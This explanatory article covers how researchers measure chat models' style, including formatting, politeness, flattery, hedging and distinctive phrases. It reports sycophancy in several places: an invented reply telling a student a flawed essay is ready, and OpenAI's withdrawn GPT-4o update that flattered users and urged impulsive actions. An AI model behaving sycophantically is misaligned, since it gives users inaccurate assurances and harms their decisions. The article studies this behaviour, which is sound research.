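# How chat models from different developers differ in politeness, flattery, formatting and tone

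## What a style profile is and what shapes it

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained to hold a conversation. The best-known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Chat models from different companies often agree on simple questions of fact but phrase and present their answers differently. One states only the fact, while another first compliments the question, puts the key phrase in bold and ends by offering more help. A model's style profile is the set of such habits that someone has measured, covering the manner of its answers rather than their content.

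Correct replies to a request to expand the acronym HTTP can differ only in their delivery or in extras that nobody requested. In an example from *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answers this request concisely, while the Claude and Mistral models are more engaging and use bold text and emoji. A single reply could be a fluke, so a style profile needs hundreds of prompts. It also needs comparisons, because the paper defines a trait as any characteristic that distinguishes one model's responses from those of other models on a given set of prompts. The paper's toolkit has a judge model compare answers in pairs. Under this definition, GPT-5.5 is more concise than certain rivals on certain questions, and the result could change with other rivals or other questions.

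The main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and Moonshot and Alibaba in China. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's leading public model is GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's is Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's is Gemini 4. Meta offers Muse Wonder, Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro, Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max, and xAI makes the Grok models. Measurements of style lag behind releases. Even the November 2026 revision of *Feedback Forensics* covers the three largest families only up to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This lag is one reason to read any style profile as describing a particular version at a particular date.

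### Manner, content and capability

Nathan Lambert, who researches language model training, centres his Interconnects essay *Character training* on the distinction between manner (how a model responds) and content (what it tells the user), and places a model's character in manner. As a rough test, a trait belongs to manner if an editor could remove it from an answer without changing any claim, recommendation or decision.

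Refusals show how style can vary while the decision stays the same. Lambert's course lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* presents several versions of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that researchers had trained towards different personalities. When a user asks where to buy steroids, every version refuses. The ordinary version does so in five words, the sarcastic one suggests that the user plans to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one describes rivers carving stone. The content also differs slightly, since some of the longer refusals mention legal supplements or a doctor and the short one does not.

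Capability is what a model can do, whatever its tone. Findeis and colleagues restrict their definition to traits that do not depend on capability, but their list of 40 hand-picked traits includes "is more factually correct", which is hard to see as a matter of style.

*Creative Priming* (2026) shows why the boundary between style and content needs watching. The study compares ways of training a model to give less predictable answers. In one test, the models had to name a fighter. The reference model, a fixed model used as the baseline for comparison, named the obvious fighter and added a blurb. One training method produced a single terse line, another produced a bulleted analysis with bold text, and a third produced flowing prose about a different fighter. A program that only scores how far each text is from the reference answer would register change in every case, so the study also measures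 length and formatting separately.

In the other study, *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), researchers told a model to write like an expert. Its vocabulary changed, as one would expect, but its answers also gained new causal explanations, alternative approaches, risk scenarios and caveats, and were less efficient. Asking for an expert tone therefore changed the advice users got. "Manner" is still a useful category, but a change in manner can also change the content, so anyone who compares two models' styles has to check whether the answers still make the same claims.

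### Four groups of traits

Most of the traits that users notice fall into four groups. The first is formatting and length, which covers word count, headings, lists, bold text and emoji. Models produce most of this formatting with markdown, plain-text codes that the chat window turns into layout. The second is politeness and warmth, which covers courteous wording, friendliness, enthusiasm, empathy and how casual or formal the language is. The third is praise and agreement, which covers compliments to the user and how readily the model agrees with the user's views. The fourth is confidence and hedging, which covers how firmly the model states its claims.

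Findeis and colleagues sort their 40 traits a little differently, into format, tone, engagement and sycophancy, safety and harm, and reasoning and justification. The safety category includes refusing to answer and suggesting illegal activities. These are decisions about content, so they fall outside a style profile in the narrow sense, even though they affect the experience of using a model.

Formatting is easy to measure because a program can count asterisks. Warmth is harder. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the training methods behind chat models, gives two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. Both recommend a practice run and some rest, and no single word distinguishes them, but the blunt reply tells the user to stop overthinking it, while the warm one begins by acknowledging that the situation sounds stressful.

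The social traits are also easy to confuse with one another, but an invented example helps to distinguish them. A student asks whether a new essay is ready to hand in, adding that it took all weekend and that the last two got bad marks. The essay's opening says the First World War began in 1915. A bare answer would be "No. The war began in 1914."

- Politeness is wording that shows regard for the other person's feelings and freedom: "Not quite yet, I'm afraid. Would you mind changing the date to 1914?"
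- Empathy acknowledges how the other person feels: "Two bad marks in a row are discouraging, especially after a whole weekend's work. The date still needs to be 1914."
- Flattery is praise beyond what the user or the work merits: "You write like a professional historian! Just change the date to 1914."
- Sycophancy is the wider habit of telling users what they want to hear: "Yes, it's ready. Hand it in with confidence."

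Only the sycophantic reply leaves the student with the wrong date. Sycophancy therefore affects the content of a reply as well as its manner, unlike politeness, and a model can be sycophantic without praising the user. OpenAI had to recognise this in the spring of 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

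Flattery is hard to measure because whether a compliment is flattery depends on whether the work deserved it, and counting compliments doesn't show whether it did. Findeis and colleagues measure the trait "compliments the user's question or prompt", which is a fair proxy for flattery when the user asks how to boil an egg but a poor one when the user has submitted a good poem. The word "empathy" describes only the text of a reply, which can acknowledge distress whether or not anything in the model corresponds to concern.

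### Positive and negative politeness

Linguists distinguish between positive and negative politeness, following work by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. Despite the names, neither is better than the other. Positive politeness builds rapport through compliments, interest in the other person, and signals that the two are on the same side. Negative politeness avoids imposing, so the speaker is indirect, apologises, asks instead of telling, and leaves the other person room to decline.

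Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, give two ways to express the same doubt about someone's plan. The negative version is "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal". In the positive version, the speaker says they love the person's creativity and wonders whether the two of them could build on it. Both are polite, but many people would find the first chilly and some would find the second gushing. A politeness score alone doesn't show which of them a model tends to produce.

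Zhao and Hawkins had people and three language models write feedback on performances such as a concert or a presentation, after telling the writer how good the performance was on a scale from zero to three hearts. Both people and models used more positive politeness as the performance improved. People also used less negative politeness when they had good news to give, but the models kept more of it. Zhao and Hawkins worry that a listener may take hedged praise for faint praise. The three models date from 2024, so the pattern may well not hold for current ones, but the method of separating positive from negative politeness still applies.

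Hedging is wording that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "it is possible that". It is one tool of negative politeness, but it can also report uncertainty. A model that writes "This might not compile" may have already found a missing bracket and be softening the criticism, or it may be unsure whether the code will compile. A high count of hedges can therefore mean that a model is tactful, unsure, or repeating a verbal habit, and you need the context to tell which.

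### Where a model's manner comes from

A language model first learns to predict text, and at this stage it has hardly any style of its own as an assistant. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B at this stage with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain, an internet gambling law and that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, responds to the same words with two tidy sentences on Bush and his terms of office. This further training, called post-training, turns a text predictor into a chat assistant.

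Post-training usually starts with people or existing models writing good replies to a wide range of prompts, which the new model learns to reproduce. If these examples open with "Certainly!" and end with a question, the model's replies will tend to do so as well. According to Lambert, much of the work on a model's character is routine cleanup of the training data, such as filtering out stock phrases.

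Trainers next collect preference data by showing raters two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer. They use many thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives higher scores to the kinds of answers raters preferred. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because each score applies to a whole answer, whereas training on examples works one piece of text at a time, reinforcement learning is well suited to shaping qualities such as overall length or warmth.

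Training on raters' preferences also produces habits that no one chose. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55 times in 100. The reward model may learn to give length a small bonus, and because training favours higher-scoring answers, the chat model can end up far wordier than any rater wanted. Developers try to offset such effects by combining several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written rules and whether users like the answer, and says the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

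Developers can shape style more deliberately by describing the character they want in prose, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Such a document can be used in training. In one method, the model writes user questions that bear on a desired trait, answers each several times, and ranks its answers by how well they express the trait, which produces preference data without human raters. The document can also state the intended result, so that outsiders can check the finished model against it. Lambert treats these two uses as distinct in principle, though he sees the companies' methods converging. A good document guarantees little by itself, because much depends on how hard the developer works to make the model follow it.

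All of this changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A system prompt shapes the output without changing the weights. It is a block of standing instructions that the developer, or a company building an application, places before the user's first message, and it may ask for short answers, forbid emoji or set a role. Developers can change it quickly. When the GPT-4o update went wrong, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night as a stopgap, then began restoring the older model on the Monday, which took about another 24 hours. But instructions hold less firmly than training. In tests that Lambert describes, users could easily talk a model out of a character set by a system prompt, while a character trained into the weights persisted. The same model can have one profile in its developer's own app and another in a product with a different system prompt.

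Users make the final adjustments to style, either by asking for a terse reply, for example, in the message itself or by changing a setting. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that in December 2025 ChatGPT gained controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headings and lists, and emoji, each of which can be set to more, less or default. OpenAI's help page for these controls, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, presents them as a way to change the tone while keeping the same capabilities. The controls were still there the following October, when Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, observed that most people had never opened them. If that is right, most people get the default style.

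These layers affect one another. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models began to use metaphors about goblins and gremlins often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this habit to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy's system prompt called for playful language, and the reward signal OpenAI used to train models to follow it unintentionally tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures. The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt, and some of the model's answers containing goblins were included in the example answers for later training. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and showed the same habit. The company added an instruction against it to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex.

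## Choosing the prompts, model versions and settings

Training, system prompts and user settings all affect how a model answers, so anyone comparing models has to decide which to hold constant. The right choice depends on the purpose. A researcher may want to know how a model behaves by default, while a company may want to know what its customers will see in an app. Some wrong choices are easy to miss in the results.

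### Prompts

The choice of prompts determines which traits can appear. Bold text and lists suit a request to compare five laptops better than a question about whether it is wrong to eat meat, which calls for more tact. Findeis and colleagues measure each trait's relevance, the share of answer pairs in which the judge model finds that the two answers differ in that trait. They compare relevance across three public collections. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations on controversial and value-laden topics, and MultiPref mixes prompts from several older collections.

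| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| More structured formatting | 71% | 47% | 20% |
| More bold and italics | 60% | 31% | 2% |
| More polite | 42% | 34% | 58% |
| More ethical considerations | 19% | 27% | 48% |
| Compliments the question | 17% | 14% | 7% |
| Agrees with the user even if wrong | 5% | 2% | 5% |

Nearly every pair of models differs in answer length, whatever the topic. In PRISM, models hardly differ in their use of bold text, but they differ more in politeness than in the Arena data. Findeis and colleagues think the subject matter probably explains such differences between the collections, but part of the reason may be that the collections contain answers from different models. Sending all the prompts to the same models would show how much the subject matter contributes.

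In a test with 500 prompts, a relevance of 2% leaves only ten pairs to judge. The score will be close to zero even if one model uses bold text in all ten and the other never does. A poor choice of prompts is therefore easy to mistake for a finding that the models are alike. Relevance helps to tell the two apart. If it is high and the score is still near zero, each model showed the trait more in about half of the pairs. If it is low, someone should read a sample of the answers before concluding anything.

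Prompts from real users have natural wording and a realistic mix of subjects, but they are less useful for studying rare behaviour. A study of sycophancy, for example, needs prompts in which users make mistakes. A random sample may contain few of these, so it makes sense to write some.

All the models should get the same prompts, because differences between prompts could easily affect the responses more than differences between models. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compares three Claude models in real conversations and finds that the differences between models are small relative to the variation across conversations. The largest average lean Anthropic reports for any of the three is Opus 4.7's towards caution, at 0.24 standard deviations from the overall mean.

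Findeis and colleagues compared models on 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena. They measured each trait's strength, a score from -1 to 1 for how much more often a model shows the trait than the reference model does. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.34 for bold and italics, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.41. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many prompts.

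### Model version

A product name is often too vague to identify a model. In the first version of their paper, Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-5 a strength of -0.65 for bold and italics, meaning it used them less than the reference model, GPT-4o. In the current version, GPT-5-Chat, a variant for ChatGPT, scores +0.69. Both versions use the same judge and reference model, and the scores of other models barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 0.69 to 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 0.11. The difference in the GPT-5 scores is therefore almost certainly a real difference between two models that share the name.

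A dated model identifier is the better choice where a developer offers one. Findeis and colleagues list GPT-5 as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but "gpt-5-chat" has no date, so the developer could later attach that name to a newer model. Saving every answer also allows researchers to study a model after it becomes unavailable. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick is no longer accessible, but Findeis and colleagues could still analyse it because the Chatbot Arena team had published its answers.

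### App or programming interface

Most people use a chat model in its developer's app, but researchers usually use the programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. The two can give different results. In the first version of the paper by Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4o's answer to the HTTP question has more bold text and emoji in ChatGPT than through the programming interface. This single example doesn't show how much the two differ on average. The cause might be the app's system prompt or a different version of GPT-4o behind the same name.

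The programming interface suits a study of the models themselves, because the researcher controls the settings and can send thousands of requests. Findeis and colleagues reached all their models this way, through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, so their scores may not match what a ChatGPT or Gemini user sees. A study of users' experience should collect answers in the apps, from new accounts with default settings and no memory of earlier chats. If an app's answers differ from the published profile of a model of the same name, one of the first things to check is whether the profile was based on answers from the app or the programming interface.

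### System prompt and reasoning

Testing without a system prompt comes closer to measuring the habits a model learned in training, while including one is better for studying a particular product. The two approaches can give opposite impressions. For example, a test of GPT-5.5 in Codex might find no mentions of goblins because the system prompt there includes an instruction to avoid them, even though the model still has the habit elsewhere. Researchers should use the same system prompt, or none, for every model unless they are studying the developers' own prompts.

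Many current models can also reason at length before they answer, and users or programmers can often choose how much. More reasoning could change the manner of an answer as well as its accuracy. It may explain part of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5-Chat, but these are separate models, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect. A proper test would run one model on the same prompts at two reasoning settings. For a general comparison, the developer's default is the natural choice, since most people get that setting. Only the final answer should count towards length and formatting, because counting the reasoning could make a model that gives short answers appear wordy.

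### Language

A ranking from English prompts may not hold in other languages. For its study of Claude, Anthropic sampled 309,815 Claude.ai conversations, about 5,000 for each combination of three models and 20 languages. The conversations took place during a two-week period in May 2026 (Tran, 2026, *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*). All of them involved subjective tasks, such as advice on whether to take a new job. Claude labelled each conversation for the presence of 339 values, including encouragement and accuracy, and the researchers reduced these labels to four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour.

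Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite wording and humour and was more affirming of users' ideas and work. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it was more inclined to challenge assumptions, correct details and ask for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and could come away with different impressions of how good the plan is.

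This is good evidence that language matters, since it comes from real answers and the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. But users did not send the same prompts in each language, so the controls may have missed some differences. Claude also did the labelling, and it might label customary courtesy in Hindi as special warmth. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four scales capture only about 15% of the remaining variation. The study also covers only Claude, so it doesn't show whether GPT or Gemini models shift in the same way.

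A 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* compares models from several developers, but on a personality test rather than on politeness, flattery, formatting or tone. According to *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, researchers in China tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat. They used the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-item test for humans that covers five broad traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. Each model took the test 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and Le Chat also took it 30 times in French, for 330 tests in total. Several models gave noticeably different answers in different languages.

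However, those answers are self-descriptions, and a model may rate itself as more considerate in Chinese than in English without writing more considerate replies. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier research on model personality for relying on such self-reports with little check against behaviour. It is also unclear whether the questionnaires suit language models. Psychologists developed and validated them for humans, as Zierahn (2026) notes in *A Psychometric Critique of Big Five Testing in Large Language Models*, which examines their suitability using 244 models. A study of style should therefore score what models write. It can also include a questionnaire, as in the research described in Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026), which covers the self-descriptions of seven models and the traits of texts that models generated.

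The most direct way to test the effect of language would be to send every model the same prompts, carefully translated. Fluent speakers need to check the translations, because a stiff or oddly formal prompt may get a stiff answer. They also need to check the judge model, which may be worse at rating tone in some languages than in others.

### One turn or many

Single questions are easy to run and give every model exactly the same input, but they show only the style of a model's first reply. In a longer conversation, the model also responds to its own earlier answers and to the user's way of writing. Anthropic lists mirroring the user's tone and formality among Sonnet 4.6's distinctive behaviours, so its style with a chatty user might well drift over twenty messages. A character that comes only from a system prompt may also fade, since users easily talked models out of such characters in the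 tests that Lambert describes.

Neither of the main studies here can measure how a model's tone drifts during a conversation. Findeis and colleagues score one answer per prompt, and Anthropic labels each conversation as a whole. Neither could distinguish a model that starts formally and becomes chummy by the tenth message from one that is moderately friendly throughout.

To measure drift over a conversation, researchers can write the user's messages in advance and compare the model's first answer with its last. Every model then receives the same messages, but by the fourth message the script may no longer fit what the model has said. Another language model could play the user and respond naturally, but each chat model would then have a different conversation. A script seems the better starting point for comparing developers, provided that its messages make sense after almost any answer (e.g.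 "Can you make that simpler?").

### Absolute scores or a reference model

Absolute numbers are best for traits that a program can count, such as words or emoji, because they are easy to understand and remain valid when new models appear. For tone, Findeis and colleagues observe that it may be simpler to say which of two answers is friendlier than to score friendliness consistently across many answers. They therefore compare every model with the 20 November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Because the reference model is fixed, a new model needs only one set of comparisons to be placed on the same scale as the older ones.

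Strength measures only how often a model shows more of a trait than the reference model, not how much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat have almost the same score for bold text, 0.71 and 0.69, but one could use twice as much of it as the other. If several models all score close to 1 or -1, the reference model is too different from them to help distinguish between them. Comparing the models directly avoids this. That is expensive for ten models, which form 45 pairs, but three models form only three pairs, the same number of comparisons as testing each against a reference model.

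### An example plan

Suppose a researcher in December 2026 wants to know how GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 differ in their default style. The main run below measures this for single messages in English. The side checks, most of which reuse 50 of the prompts, test whether the results depend on the settings.

| Choice | Main run | Side check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 300 everyday requests from Findeis and colleagues' set, 100 opening questions from PRISM, 100 pieces of users' work to assess (50 good, 50 flawed) | Report each group separately |
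| Version | Exact identifier and date for every request | Repeat 50 prompts to see how much answers vary by chance |
| Channel | Programming interface | 50 prompts in each developer's app |
| System prompt | None | 50 prompts with the same customer-service instructions |
| Reasoning | Developer's default | 50 prompts at the highest setting |
| Language | English | 50 prompts in Hindi |
| Turns | One | 20 scripts with six user messages each |
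| Scoring | Counts for formatting, direct comparison of all three pairs for tone | GPT-4o as reference model on the 300 everyday requests |

The 100 pieces of work test for flattery, since praise for the flawed ones is stronger evidence of it than praise for the good ones. For the last check, the researcher can use the answers that Findeis and colleagues have published, which also makes the new scores comparable with theirs. The researcher should also record refusals and failed requests. Findeis and colleagues lost 29 of 5,000 comparisons to refusals, failures and empty answers, which is harmless unless one model accounts for most of them.

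The main run produces 1,500 answers and the side checks another 1,110. If relevance is similar to that in the older data, any two models' answers would differ in their use of bold text in about 180 of the 300 everyday pairs, but in only about two of the 100 PRISM pairs. They would differ in politeness in about 126 of the everyday pairs and 58 of the PRISM pairs. The smaller groups can reveal only large differences, because the margin of error on a strength score can reach about 0.2 in either direction with 100 prompts and almost 0.3 with 50. That is precise enough to detect a contrast like the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5-Chat, but detecting a difference of 0.1 between an app and the programming interface would need a much larger check.

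## Counting formatting, emoji, hedges and typical phrases

Once the answers are saved, a short program can measure many traits without anyone having to judge them. Counting takes little effort, and two people who apply the same rules to the same answers get the same numbers. The rules have to be written with some care, because most symbols and words have more than one use.

| Trait | Simple rule | Typical error |
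|---|---|---|
| Words | Count the strings between spaces, leaving out markdown codes | Program code inflates the total |
| Headings | Lines that start with one to six hash signs and a space | Comments in Python code look the same |
| Bold spans | Text between two pairs of asterisks | Some bold lines are really headings |
| List items | Lines that start with a hyphen, an asterisk or a number | A line of dialogue can start with a hyphen |
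| Emoji | Characters that the Unicode standard lists as emoji | The broadest Unicode list includes ordinary digits |
| Exclamation marks | The character itself | In many programming languages it means "not" |
| Opening compliments | First sentence contains a phrase such as "great question" | The rule misses compliments in fresh wording |
| Closing questions | Last sentence ends with a question mark | "Let me know if you'd like more" has none |
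| Hedges | Words from a list, such as "might" | Many of the words have other meanings |

Removing blocks of code before counting prevents several of these errors.

### A worked example

Suppose someone in England asks two models when to plant tomatoes outside. Model A answers in 15 words:

> Late May. A cold night might still kill them, so always check the forecast first.

Model B takes 60:

> Great question! Tomatoes hate frost, so timing matters.
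>
> - **Plant out:** Late May is usually safe.
> - **Harden off:** For a week beforehand, put the pots outside by day and bring them in at night.
> - **Feed:** You may start once the first fruits appear.
>
> A cold spring could delay all of this by a week 🍅 Would you like some tips on staking?

The hedge list for this example has six words: "may", "might", "could", "perhaps", "probably" and "usually". The program ignores capital letters.

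| Trait | A | B | A per 1,000 words | B per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bold spans | 0 | 3 | 0 | 50 |
| List items | 0 | 3 | 0 | 50 |
| Emoji | 0 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Opening compliments | 0 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Closing questions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Matches with the hedge list | 2 | 4 | 133 | 67 |
| Real hedges, checked by hand | 1 | 2 | 67 | 33 |

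Three of the six matches are not hedges, because both answers name the month of May and "You may start" gives permission. The real hedges are "might" in A's answer and "usually" and "could" in B's. B hedges twice as often per answer, but A hedges twice as often per 1,000 words, so a claim that one model "hedges more" is unclear unless it gives the unit.

### Choosing the unit

For a set of answers from one model, the three usual measures are:

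- Count per answer = total count ÷ number of answers
- Rate per 1,000 words = 1,000 × total count ÷ total number of words
- Share of answers = answers with at least one instance ÷ number of answers

The count per answer is closest to what a user sees. The rate per 1,000 words corrects for length, so it suits hedges and other features that can occur in any sentence. For a feature that can occur only once per answer, the share of answers that contain it is a much better measure. If two models open every answer with a compliment, and one averages 50 words per answer while the other averages 500, the share is 100% for both, but the rates are 20 and 2 per 1,000 words.

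The share of answers that contain emoji is also less affected by a few extreme answers than the average number of emoji per answer. If one model puts 30 emoji in one answer out of ten and another puts a single emoji in all ten, the first averages three per answer and the second only one, although the second model's users see emoji every time. The shares are 10% for the first model and 100% for the second.

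A smaller problem with the rate per 1,000 words is how to combine answers of different lengths. If A's and B's answers about tomatoes came from the same model, pooling them would give three hedges in 75 words, or 40 per 1,000. Averaging their separate rates would give 50, because the 15-word answer would count as much as the 60-word one. Pooling is usually better when some answers are very short. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pools its texts this way and also reports the share of texts with at least one instance.

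Published rates often need converting before anyone can compare them. Liao and colleagues count per 100 words, while a study of the journal *Science* described in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) counts hedges per 10,000 words. These are easy to convert, but a rate per sentence is hard to convert unless the researchers also report sentence length.

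### Hedge word lists

Most hedge lists draw on the work of Ken Hyland, a linguist who studies academic writing. His examples come from research articles and include phrases such as "it seems that". *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) quotes some of them. Words that nearly always hedge in a biology paper may have a different function in a recipe from a chat model.

"May" is the best-known word that a list can miscount as a hedge, but "could" can also describe a past ability ("she could swim at four"), and "about" often just introduces a topic. A longer list might also have counted "appear" in B's answer, where it refers to fruit. Some hedges are not the model's own, as when it summarises an article's claim that prices may rise. A list also misses hedges that contain none of its words, such as "I wouldn't bet on it".

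Lists of boosters, words that strengthen a claim, have the same weakness. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares advice that people and language models gave to quiz-takers. People hedged roughly 40% more often than the models, as counted with Hyland's list. The results for boosters were less consistent, and the study suggests that the booster list may be at fault, since it includes "so", "right" and "well".

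Rules about context remove some of these errors. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, count "think", "feel" and "believe" as hedges only in first-person claims such as "I think this is wrong". The pattern-based classifier in *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?* (2023) has an F1 score of 94.7 out of 100, which combines the share of flagged phrases that are hedges with the share of hedges that the classifier flags. A perfect score may be impossible because some cases are ambiguous. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, found ambiguous cases even in simple retellings of Road Runner cartoons.

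Anyone using a list should therefore read a sample of the matches from each model, along with some sentences that had no match. If every model gets the same prompts, some errors will roughly cancel out, since a question about planting dates tends to produce the word "May" from all of them. But if one model often writes "you may" where others write "you can", its answers will still look less confident than they are.

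Even a perfect count of hedge words would miss some expressions of doubt. Liao and colleagues asked models to revise paragraphs from research papers to hold up under peer review, then looked for added qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported. One example was "these gains do not by themselves establish that", which contains no "may" or "perhaps". Instead of counting words, they had a language model label every sentence. It found 1.30 such qualifications per 100 words in GPT-6-astra's revisions of paragraphs analysing results, against 0.04 in the originals.

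### Finding a model's typical phrases

Researchers can count hedges from a list they chose in advance, or compare all the words that two models use and pick out those whose frequencies differ most.

Karolina Rudnicka (2025), a linguist, compared ChatGPT's and Gemini's word choices in *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, an article for Scientific American. She used an existing collection of several hundred short texts on diabetes. ChatGPT used "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the reverse. The phrase "high blood sugar" appeared 158 times in Gemini's texts and 25 times in ChatGPT's. Gemini used "blood glucose levels" only once.

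Rudnicka also applied Delta, a method for identifying authors that compares how often texts use common words. A smaller distance means a closer match. A random tenth of ChatGPT's texts had a distance of 0.92 from all of ChatGPT's texts and 1.49 from Gemini's. For a tenth of Gemini's texts, the distances were 0.84 from Gemini's and 1.45 from ChatGPT's.

The differences in word counts are striking, but they cover one topic and two products, and the article gives neither the model versions nor the prompts. If the prompts for Gemini asked for plainer language, that alone could explain its use of "sugar". The Delta figures also make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because each sample is part of the set it matched. The study shows that these two sets of texts differ in vocabulary, but more topics would be needed to tell whether Gemini generally uses more everyday words.

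### Naming the model behind a text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest early test of this kind in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. Between late November 2024 and early February 2025, they collected 11,000 answers to the same prompts from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 answers per model and used it to identify which model wrote each of the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With only two candidate models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek to 99.9% for Gemini and DeepSeek.

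To find out what gave the models away, Sun and colleagues altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy, five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or markdown | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Markdown only, with the text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
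| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Formatting alone was enough to identify which model wrote most answers, but removing it lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, because word choice was usually enough to tell the models apart. In a separate test on four small open models, telling the models to write plain text lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%. With the chat models, even the first word, or part of a word, of an answer gave about 50% accuracy.

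The results for paraphrases and translations are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' answers also differ in meaning, which is plausible because a paraphrase of a recipe keeps the ingredients. But a paraphrase may also keep the length, the order of points and some of the wording, so a high score in this test shows that the models' answers differ, but not how much of the difference is style.

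A simpler classifier, which used only the frequencies of single words and word pairs, reached 85.5%. Its advantage is that people can see which phrases most affected its predictions. The table shows some of the phrases that Sun and colleagues list for each model, along with the model's formatting habits.

| Model | Typical phrases | Markdown habits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | "certainly", "such as", "overall", "utilize" | Headings as titles, bold key points in numbered lists |
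| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "according to", "based on", "appears to" | Many answers with no bold or headings, plain lists |
| Grok-2 | "not only", "but also", "remember", "might" | Bold and headings more often than Claude |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | "crucial", "essentially", "here's a breakdown" | Far more italics than the others |
| DeepSeek-V3 | "below is", "in summary", "certainly", "may" | Bold and headings more often than Claude |

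These phrases best distinguish the five models, so they aren't necessarily the ones each model uses most. They also depend on the prompts. For example, "according to the text" is also on Claude's list, but Claude can write it only when a user has supplied a text. All five models are now old, so the table describes how they wrote in early 2025 and is a poor guide to what their successors write.

### Tests on newer models

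The general finding has held up, with some limits. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Length, layout, punctuation and repetition identified the source of 52% of answers, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Words and short strings of letters identified 80%, and all the features together identified 81%.

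Modarres and colleagues then cut the opening and closing words and removed all formatting, capitals, punctuation and emoji. Accuracy fell to 26% with length and layout features and to 68% with vocabulary. When a language model paraphrased the answers before this stripping, accuracy with all the features together was still 56%. Modarres and colleagues had more candidate models, fewer than 800 prompts and a simpler classifier, so the difference between their 81% and the 97.1% from early 2025 doesn't show that models have become more alike.

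Accuracy depended heavily on the type of task. It was 95% for arguments and advice and 88% for creative writing, but only 36% when the models had to rewrite a text. *Beyond Via* (2026) is consistent with this. It applies the method of Sun and colleagues to research abstracts that models had polished, and reaches about 60% with four model families. When the user supplies most of the words, the model chooses fewer of them, so a style comparison based on editing tasks would tend to find smaller differences than one based on requests for advice.

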